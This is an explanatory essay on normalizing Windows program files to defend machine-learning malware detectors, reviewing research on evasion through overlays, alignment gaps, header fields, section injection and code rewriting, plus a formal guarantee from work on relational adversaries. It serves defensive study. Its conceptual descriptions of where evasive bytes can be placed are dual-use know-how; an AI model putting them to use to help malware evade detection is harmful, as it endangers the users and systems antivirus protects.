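# Input normalization against reusable malware transformations, and how attackers adapt

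## What is a reusable malware transformation, and what would normalization remove?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom, or giving an outsider control of a machine. Antivirus products look for it partly with static detectors, which classify a file without running it. Many static detectors now use machine learning. Engineers train a model on large collections of harmful and harmless files, the model scores each new file, and the product flags every file whose score passes a threshold.

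A Windows program contains many bytes that do not affect what it does. An attacker can change these bytes to lower a detector's score below the threshold while the malware still works as before. Some of these changes help with only one sample. A change that works on many samples with little or no tailoring is a reusable transformation, which researchers also call a universal attack.

Input normalization is a defence against reusable transformations. Before the detector receives a file, a normalizer rewrites it into a standard version, called the normal form, by deleting the changeable bytes or setting them to fixed values. Two files that differ only in those bytes then have the same normal form. Which bytes the normalizer can safely delete depends on how Windows stores and starts a program.

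### The layout of a Windows program

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) divides the contents of a PE file into headers, sections, and data at the end that is never loaded into memory.

The file begins with the DOS header, which dates from Microsoft's operating system of the 1980s. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020), modern Windows needs only two things from this header: the letters MZ at the start, which mark the file type, and a four-byte number that gives the position of the real header further on. The DOS stub, which follows the DOS header, is a few instructions that print "This program cannot be run in DOS mode" if someone runs the file in DOS.

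The real header, called the PE header, records the type of processor the program needs, the number of sections and the time of creation. The optional header follows it and, despite its name, is required in every program. It holds the address where execution starts, the alignment rules for the rest of the file, and pointers to tables such as the import table, which lists the library functions the program calls. The last header, the section table, has one entry for each section, a block of code or data that Windows loads into memory. By convention, the .text section holds the program's code, .data holds its variables, and .rsrc holds its icons and menus.

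A section has one size on disk and another in memory. Microsoft's documentation requires the size on disk to be a multiple of the file alignment, a number in the optional header. If the alignment is 512 bytes, a section with 1,300 bytes of content must take up 1,536 bytes on disk, and the last 236 are filler. This filler is a gap, also called slack space in the literature. If the section is larger in memory than on disk, Windows fills the difference with zeros.

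The overlay is any data after the last section in a program file. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of malware detectors, notes that the Windows loader, which starts programs, ignores the overlay. It often contains debug information. A running program can still open its own file on disk and read the overlay, as many installers do, so bytes that the loader doesn't map into memory can still be useful.

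*Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the two stages of the Windows loader. The kernel first checks the headers and sets up memory for the new program. A system library then adjusts addresses, loads the libraries that the program imports and jumps to the program's first instruction. At both stages, the loader follows pointers from one structure to the next and skips whatever no pointer leads to. A detector that reads the whole file also takes in the skipped bytes, so a megabyte of overlay that Windows ignores can supply most of the detector's evidence.

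There is also no single Windows loader for a normalizer to imitate. Nisi and colleagues reconstructed, largely by hand, the checks in Windows XP, Windows 7 and Windows 10, and found that the three versions disagree about which files are valid. Antivirus and analysis tools use their own parsers, which also differ from Windows, and malware in circulation was already exploiting some of the differences. A normalizer is another parser, so any bytes it deletes might be ones that the victim's version of Windows would have used.

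### Raw bytes and engineered features

Research on this subject often uses two detectors, which process files differently. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that works on raw bytes without people choosing which features to look for. Its input can be more than two million steps long, with one step per byte.

MalConv turns each byte value into a point in an eight-dimensional space and cuts the file into windows of 500 bytes. It applies 128 filters, each a learned pattern detector, to every window. For filter *k* the network keeps a single number,

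*m*ₖ = max over all windows *w* of *a*ₖ(*w*),

where *a*ₖ(*w*) is the strength of the filter's response to window *w*. The 128 maxima go to a final layer that computes the score, and the positions of the windows are lost. Appended bytes leave nearly all the existing windows as they were, so a maximum can rise and hardly ever falls. If some filters respond to patterns that are common in harmless software, one window with such a pattern is enough to set the value, wherever in the file it sits. Nothing in the malicious part of the program can pull the value back down.

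Demetrio and colleagues, following an earlier analysis by Suciu and others, attribute much of MalConv's fragility to this insensitivity to position. Their experiments support this explanation: every attack they tried worked well on MalConv, while a deeper network by Johns and Coull, which keeps information about where a pattern occurs, was vulnerable mainly to attacks that move the file's contents around. So a detector's architecture already provides some of the protection that a normalizer would, though far from all of it. Research on detecting malware from raw bytes continues, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces it from MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

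EMBER, a dataset and a set of features, is an example of the older approach, in which specialists decide beforehand what to measure. *EMBER* (2018), the paper that introduced it, describes features from 1.1 million files: 900,000 for training, split equally among malicious, harmless and unlabelled files, and 200,000 for testing. The accompanying detector is a large collection of decision trees that uses 2,381 features, including header values, section properties, imported functions, the distribution of byte values, and statistics about readable text such as the number of web addresses and file paths. With default settings, the trees outperformed MalConv.

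According to figures repeated in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the original model caught more than 92.99% of malware while flagging fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. That paper still uses a 2018 EMBER model as its classifier, although there is a newer dataset, *EMBER2024* (2025). When Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on identical data, those using hand-made features did better on almost every measure, including how well they resisted attacks and how well they held up over time.

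Irrelevant bytes can still affect a detector that uses engineered features. EMBER's byte and text statistics cover the raw file, so if an attacker adds an 800-kilobyte overlay to a 200-kilobyte malicious program, the overlay supplies four-fifths of the bytes in the distribution and may supply most of the readable text. The imports and section names stay the same, which is one reason attacks on EMBER's trees have needed more elaborate and resource-intensive methods than attacks on MalConv.

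Comparisons between detectors depend on their thresholds, since a detector that flags every file catches all malware. Researchers therefore often compare detectors at the same false positive rate. For example, the detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of malware a detector catches when it mistakenly flags 1% of harmless files.

### Place, content and procedure

Attackers can reuse different parts of their work. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, give a framework that makes the parts visible. They write a manipulation as a function *h*(*x*; *δ*), where *x* is the malware and *δ* the adjustable part of the change. The attacker looks for

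the *δ* that maximizes *L*(*h*(*x*; *δ*), *y*; *θ*), subject to *g*(*δ*) ≤ *ε*.

Here *y* is the true label, *θ* is the detector's internal parameters, and the loss *L* grows as the detector's output moves towards the wrong answer. The constraint limits the size of the change, usually measured as the number of inserted and altered bytes, to at most *ε*. The function *h* must preserve the program's behaviour by design, so that no one needs to run each variant to check that it still works.

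The place is the part of the file that *h* changes, such as the overlay or a gap. Almost every PE file has the same places, so the place is the easiest of the three to reuse. The content is what the attacker puts there. It may be bytes that an algorithm computed against a particular detector, or a stretch copied from a harmless program. An attacker who finds one block that works on many samples can attach it to the next sample without having to find a new one. The procedure is the method of finding content. It can be fully reusable even when its results are not, because it can run again on each sample and produce different bytes each time.

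A defender who collects known harmful blocks of filler and searches for them is targeting content. The attacker can switch to another block, and harmless software supplies an enormous number of them. Limits on how often an outsider may query the detector target procedure. They would hurt some attackers more than others, since one method in the 2022 article needs thousands of queries, while another needs fewer because it draws on harmless content from the start. The limits would not affect an attacker who already has a working block and so needs no queries.

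Normalization targets the place an attacker modifies, whatever content the attacker puts there. If a normalizer removes the overlay completely, files that differ only in their overlays have the same normal form, so the detector returns the same score whether the attacker added zeros or bytes that took a week to compute. The defender does not have to foresee the content, which is the main attraction of normalization over training a detector on examples of past attacks. This works only if the normalizer can recognize the place and clear it without destroying something the program or the detector needs.

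### The free regions, from easy to hard

A free region is a part of a file that an attacker can fill or change without altering what the program does. Some free regions are visible from the headers, but finding others requires analyzing the whole program. The table lists them in order of how hard they are to find.

| Free region | What a normalizer has to work out |
|---|---|
| Overlay | Where the last section ends on disk |
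| Gaps | Which bytes on disk are filler that alignment left behind |
| Header fields | Which fields the victim's version of Windows ignores |
| Added sections | Whether the program ever uses a block that Windows does load |
| Unreachable code | Whether any run of the program could arrive at given instructions |
| Rewritten code | Which of many equivalent instruction sequences counts as standard |

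A normalizer can locate overlays and gaps largely by arithmetic on the section table, without understanding the program. The arithmetic can go wrong when a file breaks the alignment rules and Windows accepts it anyway.

Normalizing header fields requires knowing how the Windows loader uses them. Most of the DOS header can be changed freely, since Windows uses only the MZ mark and the pointer to the PE header. Other fields matter only in some versions of Windows, or only in combination. Attackers can also create new space in a file. Demetrio and colleagues studied attacks that do this by enlarging the header area or inserting space before the first section. Against most of the detectors they tested, an attacker needed to change only about 2% of the input bytes. A normalizer that checks only the places where filler usually sits would miss this added space.

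In section injection, the attacker adds a new section to the program, often with content from harmless software, and lists it in the section table. Windows loads it into memory like any other section, so a normalizer that keeps what the loader keeps will also keep the injected section. To decide whether to remove a section, the normalizer has to check whether the program's own code ever refers to it. Superfluous entries in the import table pose the same problem, because Windows fetches the extra functions even though the program never calls them.

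Unreachable instructions look like any others and sit in a section that the program uses. Changing them leaves the program's behavior intact only because no run ever reaches them. Proving that they are unreachable can be as hard as predicting the outcome of any condition the program may test on the way, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. A normalizer can remove the easy cases but must leave the others or guess.

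To rewrite code, an attacker replaces working instructions with others that have the same effect. Every byte of the result is used, so a normalizer has nothing to delete. It would have to translate all the equivalent versions the attacker could choose from into one, and the question of whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable in general.

Packing differs from the listed transformations. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a small routine that restores it at run time. A static detector can therefore examine almost none of the code that will run, and deleting filler does not help because all the bytes on disk are in use.

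### What counts as a realistic attack

Much early work on fooling malware detectors changed the numbers that go into the model without establishing whether a working program could have those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out what it takes to attack with real files. It describes an attack as a sequence of transformations **T** applied to an object *z*, here a program, and places four constraints on the attack.

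The transformations must be available, meaning that the attacker can carry them out automatically; adding material is often possible where removing it would break the program. The semantics must survive. Because equivalence is undecidable in general, the paper defines this through a set of tests that the original and the altered program must both pass in the same way. The result must be plausible to a human analyst who looks at it. And it must be robust to preprocessing, which the authors define as

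**A**(**T**(*z*)) = **T**(*z*) for every expected preprocessing step **A**.

A normalizer is such a step, so an attack placed in the overlay fails the fourth constraint as soon as someone deletes overlays. Pierazzi and colleagues apply the test to earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and find that several fall short. One added permissions that the app never used, which a defender could spot and drop. Another relied on calls that had no effect, which an analysis of the running program could remove. Pierazzi and colleagues advise attackers not to rely on such brittle features, because these are usually the first to change when a model improves.

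The equation is too strict if read literally. Suppose a normalizer only sets the creation time to zero. It would change almost every file, so almost every attack would fail the definition, although the detector would be just as easy to fool as before. An attacker only needs the detector to accept **A**(**T**(*z*)) as harmless, even if the normalizer changes the file. This weaker condition is the one that matters for judging a normalizer, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the normalizer and chooses changes that survive it, will aim to meet it. The paper assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, on the old principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, and warns that attackers can also exploit knowledge of the preprocessing.

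The paper's theorems also show why free regions are so valuable to attackers. An attack with real files can exist only if some change to the model's input numbers produces the wrong verdict. Such a change is necessary but not sufficient, since there may be no working program that corresponds to the new numbers. If the attacker can also set every number at will within the permitted range, success is certain. Malware authors rarely have that much control, because transplanted code brings along supporting code, which changes further features in ways that are hard to predict (side-effect features, in the paper's terms). But a corollary covers attackers who fully control only some of the numbers and can confine the search to those. An overlay comes very close to this case for a detector that reads raw bytes, because the attacker can set each byte in the overlay freely, with no side effects on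 the program. Clearing the overlay removes that part of the search space.

Normalization does not remove the rest. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack to satisfy all four constraints. It transplants working pieces of harmless apps into Android malware, and is meant to survive the removal of redundant code. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps, it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version of DREBIN, taking minutes per app. The result shows that the fourth constraint can be met, but it is little evidence of success rates on PE files, because Android apps have a different format from Windows programs.

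### From network traffic to program files

Rewriting input before inspection is older than machine-learning detectors. Network intrusion detection systems watch the traffic entering a site for signs of attack, and in the late 1990s they had a problem much like the one with PE files. Internet protocols don't specify how to handle every situation. If two overlapping fragments of a message carry different data for the same position, some computers keep the data that arrived first and others keep the data that arrived later. An attacker could send both fragments, and the monitor couldn't reliably determine which version the victim would read.

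Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), proposed a traffic normalizer, a device in the path of the traffic that resolves such ambiguities before the monitor sees them. Other researchers developed the same basic idea at the same time under the name "protocol scrubber". Handley and his colleagues went through the protocols systematically and found more than 70 possible normalizations. They acknowledged that normalization has drawbacks. For example, raising the counter that limits how far a packet may travel removes one ambiguity but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on the counter. They also expected attackers to target the normalizer itself, for instance by exhausting its memory.

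In *Malware normalization* (2005), Christodorescu, Kinder and colleagues applied normalization to programs and compared their method to traffic normalizers. Their normalizer reversed common disguises, including reordered code, and passed the result to commercial virus scanners. In *Using Code Normalization for Fighting Self-Mutating Malware*, Bruschi, Martignoni and Monga took a related approach to viruses that rewrite themselves.

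A traffic normalizer changes the traffic that the victim receives, so the monitor and the victim get the same data, however the victim's software would have interpreted the original. The analogy breaks down because a malware normalizer usually changes only the detector's copy. The victim still runs the original file, so the normalizer has to predict what Windows will do with it. Where the prediction is wrong, the detector examines a program that differs from the one the computer runs.

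The goal of normalization has also changed since 2005. Christodorescu and colleagues wanted to recover the original form of a known piece of malware that had been disguised, so that a scanner could match it against a stored signature. A machine-learning detector is supposed to judge programs that nobody has catalogued. Its normalizer has to keep the attacker's choices from affecting the score while leaving enough of the file for the model to tell harmful programs from harmless ones, but it doesn't have to recover an original.

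Repeating an old attack against a new normalizer cannot show whether normalization works against attackers who adapt. If the attack used the overlay and the normalizer deletes overlays, the attack will fail. But an attacker who knows about the deletion can put the same content into an added section, or stop using filler and rewrite the code. Adapting may take almost no extra effort. It may also take more effort per sample, succeed less often or break some of the malware, in which case the defender has gained something even though the attacks continue. An experiment needs to include adapted attacks to test whether normalization stops a class of attacks or just moves them to another part of the file.

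## When does normalization guarantee that a transformation cannot change the verdict?

Unlike an experiment, which can try only some of the changes an adaptive attacker might make, a proof can cover every change of a given kind, whatever content the attacker picks. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, a 2022 NeurIPS paper by Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, works out when normalization makes such a proof possible and how much accuracy is lost. Mihai Christodorescu co-wrote both this paper and the 2005 work on malware normalization.

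### An attacker with a list of allowed changes

Much research on fooling classifiers deals with images and limits the size of the attacker's changes, for example by letting each pixel change only slightly. A size limit makes little sense for malware, because an attacker can append a megabyte of filler with almost no effort. Wang and colleagues instead list the changes an attacker is allowed to make.

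Formally, the list is a relation *R*, a set of pairs of files. A pair (*x*, *z*) belongs to *R* if the attacker can turn *x* into *z* in one step. To model appended filler, *R* would contain every pair in which *z* is *x* with extra bytes at the end. The notation *x* →* *z* means that the attacker can get from *x* to *z* in zero or more steps. A relational attacker may choose any such *z*, with no limit on the number of steps or the size of the total change. The attacker also knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters and normalizer.

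A detector *f* is robust at a file *x* if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every *z* the attacker can reach. Robustness is worthless on its own, since a detector that flags every file is robust everywhere. The paper therefore measures robust accuracy, the probability that a randomly drawn file *x* with true label *y* satisfies

*f*(*x*) = *y*, and *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every *z* with *x* →* *z*.

This standard is demanding. A file fails if one reachable variant out of a billion gets a different verdict, even if no attacker would ever find that variant. The standard also applies to harmless files, as if someone were trying to get them flagged.

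### The condition

In the paper's method, normalize-and-predict, engineers choose a normalizer *N*, apply it to every training file, and train the detector *f* on the normal forms. For a new file *x*, the system computes *f*(*N*(*x*)), so the detector only processes normal forms.

Let *T* be any single change on the list. The guarantee rests on one condition:

*N*(*T*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*) for every file *x* and every allowed *T*.

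If the condition holds, *f*(*N*(*T*(*x*))) = *f*(*N*(*x*)), because *f* receives the same input both times. Chaining such transformations doesn't help the attacker, because *N*(*T*₂(*T*₁(*x*))) = *N*(*T*₁(*x*)) = *N*(*x*), and the same step extends to chains of any length.

The argument holds for any classifier *f*, including MalConv, EMBER's trees and a network with random weights, however well the attacker knows the model. The usual alternative, adversarial training, adds altered malware to the training data so that the model learns to recognize it. Its protection depends on which alterations the engineers found.

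The guarantee keeps the verdict the same, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the detector misses a piece of malware, it also misses every variant that the attacker can produce from it with the transformation. The guarantee also requires the detector to use only the normal form. If a product still computes the byte distribution of the original file, the attacker can change the score by altering that distribution.

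### Overlay removal meets the condition

Let *p* be the part of a file from its first byte to the end of its last section on disk, and let *o* be the overlay. The file is then *p*‖*o*, where ‖ means concatenation. The normalizer reads the headers and section table to find where *p* ends, then returns *p*.

Now the attacker appends some bytes *a*, and the file becomes *p*‖*o*‖*a*. The headers and the section table are the same as before, so the normalizer finds the same end point and

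*N*(*p*‖*o*‖*a*) = *p* = *N*(*p*‖*o*).

This holds for every possible *a*, so no choice of content helps the attacker.

The proof holds only if the normalizer removes the whole overlay. If it kept the first kilobyte, an attacker could use that kilobyte to try to change the verdict. The proof also covers only appending. Section injection changes the section table, which moves the end of *p*, so the normalizer keeps the injected bytes.

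The normal form does not have to be a working program to satisfy the condition. A normalizer that miscalculates the end of *p* and cuts off some code can still satisfy it, as long as it makes the same mistake for every variant. The detector then loses evidence, which lowers its accuracy.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose a detector can distinguish only three forms of file, and 100 files divide among them like this:

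| Form | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 35 |

Attackers can convert a program between forms A and B without changing what it does. Without normalization, the most accurate detector flags A and passes B and C. It classifies 85 files correctly, made up of 30 malicious files in A, 20 harmless files in B and 35 harmless files in C. If the attackers then convert all their malware to B, the detector passes all 40 malicious files and still flags the 5 harmless files in A, so it classifies only the 55 harmless files in B and C correctly.

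A normalizer that gives A and B the same normal form merges them into one group of 40 malicious and 25 harmless files. The detector's best choice is to flag the whole group, which makes it correct on 40 + 35 = 75 files, however the attackers distribute their malware between A and B. That is 10 points lower than the original detector's score when nobody attacks and 20 points higher when everybody does. The original detector loses one point for each malicious file that moves from A to B, so normalization scores higher once more than 10 of the 30 have moved.

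Harmless software bears the whole cost in this example. False alarms rise from 5 to 25 out of 60 harmless files, which no antivirus vendor could accept, and the overall accuracy figure hides this. A detector limited to 1% false positives could not flag the merged group at all. (It could not flag form A either, since 5 false alarms out of 60 is already about 8%.)

The example also shows why engineers should train on normal forms. Suppose they train on the original files, add the normalizer afterwards, and use B as the standard form. The detector has learned that B is mostly harmless, so it passes everything in A and B and misses all 40 malicious files, even though attackers cannot change any verdict. If the engineers train on normal forms, choosing A or B as the standard makes no difference.

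Normalizing some changes loses no useful evidence, because the files they connect would have had the same verdict anyway. Evidence is lost when malware authors and other programmers tend to choose different versions of equivalent code. Wang and colleagues give the example of two library functions that do the same job, one open-source and one secured by authentication. Most malware authors use the open-source function because it is convenient, so its presence is good evidence of malware until an attacker switches to the other. They argue that such evidence gives a false sense of security. That is true for attackers who adapt, but plenty of malware comes from people who don't, and normalization removes evidence that would help detect it.

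### Which files should share a normal form?

Some transformations let an attacker move between two versions of a program in both directions, but many only go one way. For example, an attacker can easily add an unnecessary library call to a program but cannot remove a call that the program needs.

To be robust at every file, a detector must give *x* and *z* the same verdict whenever the attacker can turn one into the other, in either direction. By following these links from file to file, one finds that the detector must give a single verdict to every file in a connected set. An earlier version of the paper takes this as its rule for normalization and merges each connected set into one normal form. The best robust accuracy that a connected set *C* can contribute is then

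Σ *μ*(*x*) *η*(*x*, *l*), summed over the files *x* in *C*,

where *μ*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs, *η*(*x*, *l*) is the probability that *x* has label *l*, and *l* is the label that makes the sum largest. In the example above, A and B contribute 0.35 × 30/35 + 0.30 × 10/30 = 0.40 and C contributes 0.35, for a total of 0.75. The earlier version defines *η* as the probability of *not* having the label, but this must be a slip, because the formula would then add up errors and choose the worst label.

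Merging all connected programs into one normal form can fail badly when the attacker's changes cannot be reversed. Suppose a detector represents each program by the library functions it uses, and the attacker can add functions but not remove them. Any two programs are then connected, because adding to each the functions that only the other has produces the same combined set. All software would have the same normal form, and the detector could not tell programs apart.

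The NeurIPS version puts *x* and *z* in the same equivalence group only if the attacker can turn each into the other (*x* →* *z* and *z* →* *x*). The normalizer replaces every program in a group with the same fixed member of that group. If the attacker can only add functions, each program is its own group, so the normalizer leaves it unchanged.

This means accepting that the detector will not be robust everywhere, which can be the better choice. Suppose two malicious files have form D, which attackers can turn into form E or F, and neither change can be reversed. Another 20 malicious files have form E, and 20 harmless files have form F. A detector that is robust on all 42 files must give them all the same verdict, so it can be right about at most 22. A detector that flags E and passes F has a robust accuracy of 40 out of 42, because it fails only on the two files with form D.

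The paper's main theorem is that merging equivalence groups does not lower the highest robust accuracy a detector can achieve. At least one detector with that accuracy gives every member of a group the same verdict, and a detector that receives only normal forms can reproduce its verdicts. To prove this, Wang and colleagues take a detector *f* with the highest robust accuracy and suppose that it gives different verdicts to two members of a group, *x* and *z*. They then change the verdict on *z* to match the verdict on *x*. Each of these files can be transformed into the other, so an attacker who starts from some other file can reach both or neither. If the attacker can reach neither, the change has no effect. If the attacker can reach both, *f* was already failing on the starting file because it gave two reachable variants different verdicts, so the change cannot lower robust accuracy.

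In the example of 100 files, a detector that distinguishes A from B has a robust accuracy of 35%, because every file in A or B counts as a failure. One that flags both gets 75%, and one that passes both gets 60%. Normalization reduced ordinary accuracy by 10 points, but any detector with the best robust accuracy would therefore have lost those points too.

The theorem shows that a good detector exists, but not that training will find it. It concerns robust accuracy, which gives no special weight to false positives. It also requires changes to be reversible, and appending bytes is reversible only if the attacker can remove them.

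Removing the overlay is harmless for a program that ignores it, so all versions of the program that differ only in their overlays form one group and the theorem applies. But removing the overlay breaks an installer that unpacks files from it. Two installers made with the same tool may differ only in their overlays, one containing a game and the other malware, and overlay removal gives both the same normal form. The guarantee against appended bytes still holds for these installers, since it needs only *N*(*T*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*), but the theorem no longer ensures that normalization doesn't reduce robust accuracy.

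### Leaving additions to adversarial training

Wang and colleagues handle one-way changes with adversarial training on normalized files. Training looks for the detector *f* that minimizes

Σ max over *A* of *L*(*f*, *A*(*N*(*x*)), *y*),

where the sum runs over the training files, *A* is an attack that alters the normalized file, and the loss *L* is large when the verdict is wrong. In practice, an attack algorithm alters each file, training adjusts the detector to classify the altered version correctly, and the two steps repeat.

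Wang and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Engineers therefore have to use faster algorithms, which may miss alterations that a patient attacker would find. Normalizing first makes the search smaller. If a program uses 10 functions and each has 3 interchangeable versions, normalization reduces the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to one.

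Another way to handle additions is to use a detector whose score can never fall when something is added. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) characterizes provably robust detectors as a preprocessing step followed by such a function.

Normalization can also let a simpler model detect malware correctly. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear detector, which adds a weight for each function a program uses and flags the program if the total exceeds a threshold. In their example, functions 1 and 1′ are interchangeable. A program is malicious if it uses functions 2 and 3; function 2 and either version of 1; or functions 3, 4 and either version of 1.

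A program with functions 2 and 4 is harmless, while one with 2 and 1′ is malicious, so 1′ must have a larger weight than function 4. But a program with 1, 1′ and 3 is harmless, while one with 1, 3 and 4 is malicious, so 1′ must have a smaller weight than function 4. No set of weights satisfies both requirements. They conflict because the detector counts the same function twice in programs that use both 1 and 1′. Once a normalizer merges the two, weights of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 for functions 1 to 4, with a threshold of 1, classify every program correctly.

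### An experiment with library functions

Wang and colleagues tested the combination on malware with a detector whose only input is which library functions (application programming interfaces, or APIs) a program uses. They drew 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs from the Sleipnir dataset, which contains 34,995 malicious and 19,696 harmless ones, and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They represented each program by 22,761 zeros and ones, with a one for each API function it used.

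The attacker could add functions or replace a function with an equivalent one. The researchers identified equivalent functions by four patterns in their names. They grouped functions with the same name in different libraries, such as the many copies of memcpy, which copies blocks of memory. They also grouped the basic and extended versions of a function, its versions for different character sets, and its ordinary and secure versions. This produced nearly 2,000 groups, of which about 500 had more than two members and the largest had 23. The normalizer replaced each group with a single value, set to 1 if the program used any function in the group.

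The researchers compared four detectors that shared the same neural network design, each on five different splits of the data. They attacked every detector with three algorithms and counted a malicious program as missed if any of the three succeeded.

| Detector | Malware missed without an attack | Malware missed under attack | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization and adversarial training | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |
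| Adversarial training against additions and replacements | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Earlier detector, adversarially trained against additions only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

Replacing one function with another in the same group doesn't change the normal form, so the rise from 5.0% to 5.5% must come entirely from added functions. Most of the successful attacks on the detector with adversarial training alone came from one algorithm, which searches each group for the most damaging combination. The researchers had left this algorithm out of the training because it was too slow. Adversarial training might have done better with more computing time, but a defender who relies on it always risks attackers searching harder than the defender did, a risk that normalization removes for replacements.

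The experiment did not test a detector with normalization but no adversarial training, so it does not show how much each contributed against additions. The false positive rates are also far above what an antivirus product could tolerate. The undefended detector already flagged 10% of harmless programs, so most of the excess does not come from the defence, but the experiment does not show how normalization would perform at 1% false positives.

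The attacks changed the zeros and ones that represent a program, and nobody built or ran an altered file. Replacing a function in a real program often takes more than a change of name. The secure version of memcpy needs an extra argument, for instance, and functions for different character sets expect text in different encodings. The experiment may therefore have allowed replacements that would have broken the malware. It also left out equivalent functions whose names do not resemble each other, which a real attacker could use. The same groups of functions defined both the attacker's replacements and the normalizer, so the defence was certain to succeed against those replacements. The experiment is better evidence about the loss in accuracy, which was small, than about how many real attacks the defence would stop.

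### When is there a single normal form?

Merging groups of API functions takes one pass over a list. Normalizing code is harder because the normalizer has to convert every version of a program to the same standard one. Wang and colleagues suggest ranking the versions, for example by how many instances of some construction they contain, and applying changes that lower the rank until no such change is available. They use only changes that an attacker could reverse, so the result stays in the same equivalence group. However, this process can stop at different results for two versions of one program, and then *N*(*T*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*) fails for that pair.

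*Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2006) examines this problem for metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code as it spreads. Such malware contains an engine with a set of rules, each of which replaces a short sequence of instructions with an equivalent one or inserts instructions that have no effect. A normalizer can try to undo these changes by applying the rules backwards, but sometimes two different rules can produce the same sequence, and reversing the wrong one gives a different program. The normalizer may also delete an instruction that looks like inserted filler but does something useful at that point in the program.

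A set of rewrite rules gives each program a single normal form if the rules are terminating and confluent. They are terminating if no sequence of rewrites can go on forever, and confluent if any two sequences that start from the same program can be continued until they reach the same result. Termination is fairly easy to ensure by applying each rule only in the direction that shortens the code. For confluence, a standard procedure finds conflicting rules and adds new ones to reconcile them, but it may run forever, and no algorithm can do this for every set of rules.

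Walenstein and colleagues tried this on W32.Evol, a virus whose engine could, by their estimate, produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ different second-generation variants. They extracted 55 rules by hand, all but five of which overlapped with others. Then they normalized 26 variants from six generations. The code had grown from 2,182 instructions in the original sample to an average of 8,455 in the sixth generation. With the incomplete set of rules, the normal forms had between 2,167 and 2,204 instructions and were more than 98% identical to that of the original sample. After the researchers added more rules by hand, all 26 variants had the same normal form.

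The guarantee requires the normal forms to be equal, so a similarity of 98% is not enough. A machine-learning detector can give different scores to two files that differ in a few dozen instructions, although 98% may be enough for a scanner that looks for a known signature. Neither version of the normalizer could check whether the program still needed a register's contents before it applied a rule, and each misapplied rules in two or three places. The approach also works only for an engine whose rules someone has extracted.

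### Why no list can cover everything

The guarantee covers the changes on the list and chains of those changes. If an attacker can make one change that the list leaves out, the proof does not apply and accuracy may fall, as it did in the paper's other experiment, on identifying who wrote a piece of source code. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker and the defender have the same list, and argue that nobody can formally evaluate a defence against unknown changes. That assumption is reasonable for a theorem, but real attackers can use changes that are not on the list.

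To cover every change that preserves a program's behaviour, a normalizer would have to return the same normal form for two programs exactly when they behave identically. No algorithm can do this for all programs, although each half of the requirement is easy to meet separately. A normalizer that returns the same file for every input always gives equivalent programs the same normal form, and one that changes nothing never merges programs that behave differently.

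To see why, take any program *M* and write two new ones. Program *P* simulates *M* without displaying *M*'s output, then shows a message if *M* finishes. Program *Q* runs forever without showing a message. *P* and *Q* behave identically exactly when *M* never finishes. With an exact normalizer *N*, one could therefore compare *N*(*P*) with *N*(*Q*) to find out whether *M* finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for every program.

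Detection has a similar limit. In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur trace it to Fred Cohen's argument that a perfect virus detector is impossible. A program could run the detector on itself and spread only if the result was "not a virus", which would make either result wrong. Chess and White later showed that there can be a single virus that no program detects without error, even when analysts have a sample and understand it completely.

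Several of these problems become decidable when the malware has limited time or memory, but Selçuk and colleagues report that some are then NP-complete, including deciding whether one program is a metamorphic variant of another. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

The proof for overlay removal still holds despite these results, because the normalizer can cut the file after its last section without analysing what the program does. The results apply to code, where a practical normalizer has to leave some equivalent programs with different normal forms, merge some programs that behave differently, or do both. If it changes code only when it can establish that behaviour stays the same, it will never merge a harmless program with a harmful one that behaves differently, but an attacker can look for equivalent versions that it fails to recognize.

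## How are overlays, gaps and headers cleaned?

A normalizer can clean a PE file by deleting the overlay, filling the gaps with zeros, and blanking or standardizing the header fields that Windows ignores. Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Burning the Adversarial Bridges*, do all three to every file before passing it to their detector. None of these steps requires running the program or analysing its code. The normalizer relies mainly on the section table, which gives each section's position on disk, size on disk and size in memory.

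*Managing PE Files With Overlays* (Mertens, 2024) gives the section sizes and positions of "Payment Confirmation.exe", a file of 750 million bytes. It contained XWorm, malware that gives an attacker control of the machine. The layout below follows from those numbers, counting the first byte as 0.

| No. | Bytes on disk | Contents | What the cleaner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–511 | Headers | Keeps the fields Windows needs, blanks others |
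| 2 | 512–588,079 | Contents of .text | Keeps them |
| 3 | 588,080–588,287 | Gap of 208 bytes | Overwrites it with zeros |
| 4 | 588,288–589,867 | Contents of .rsrc | Keeps them |
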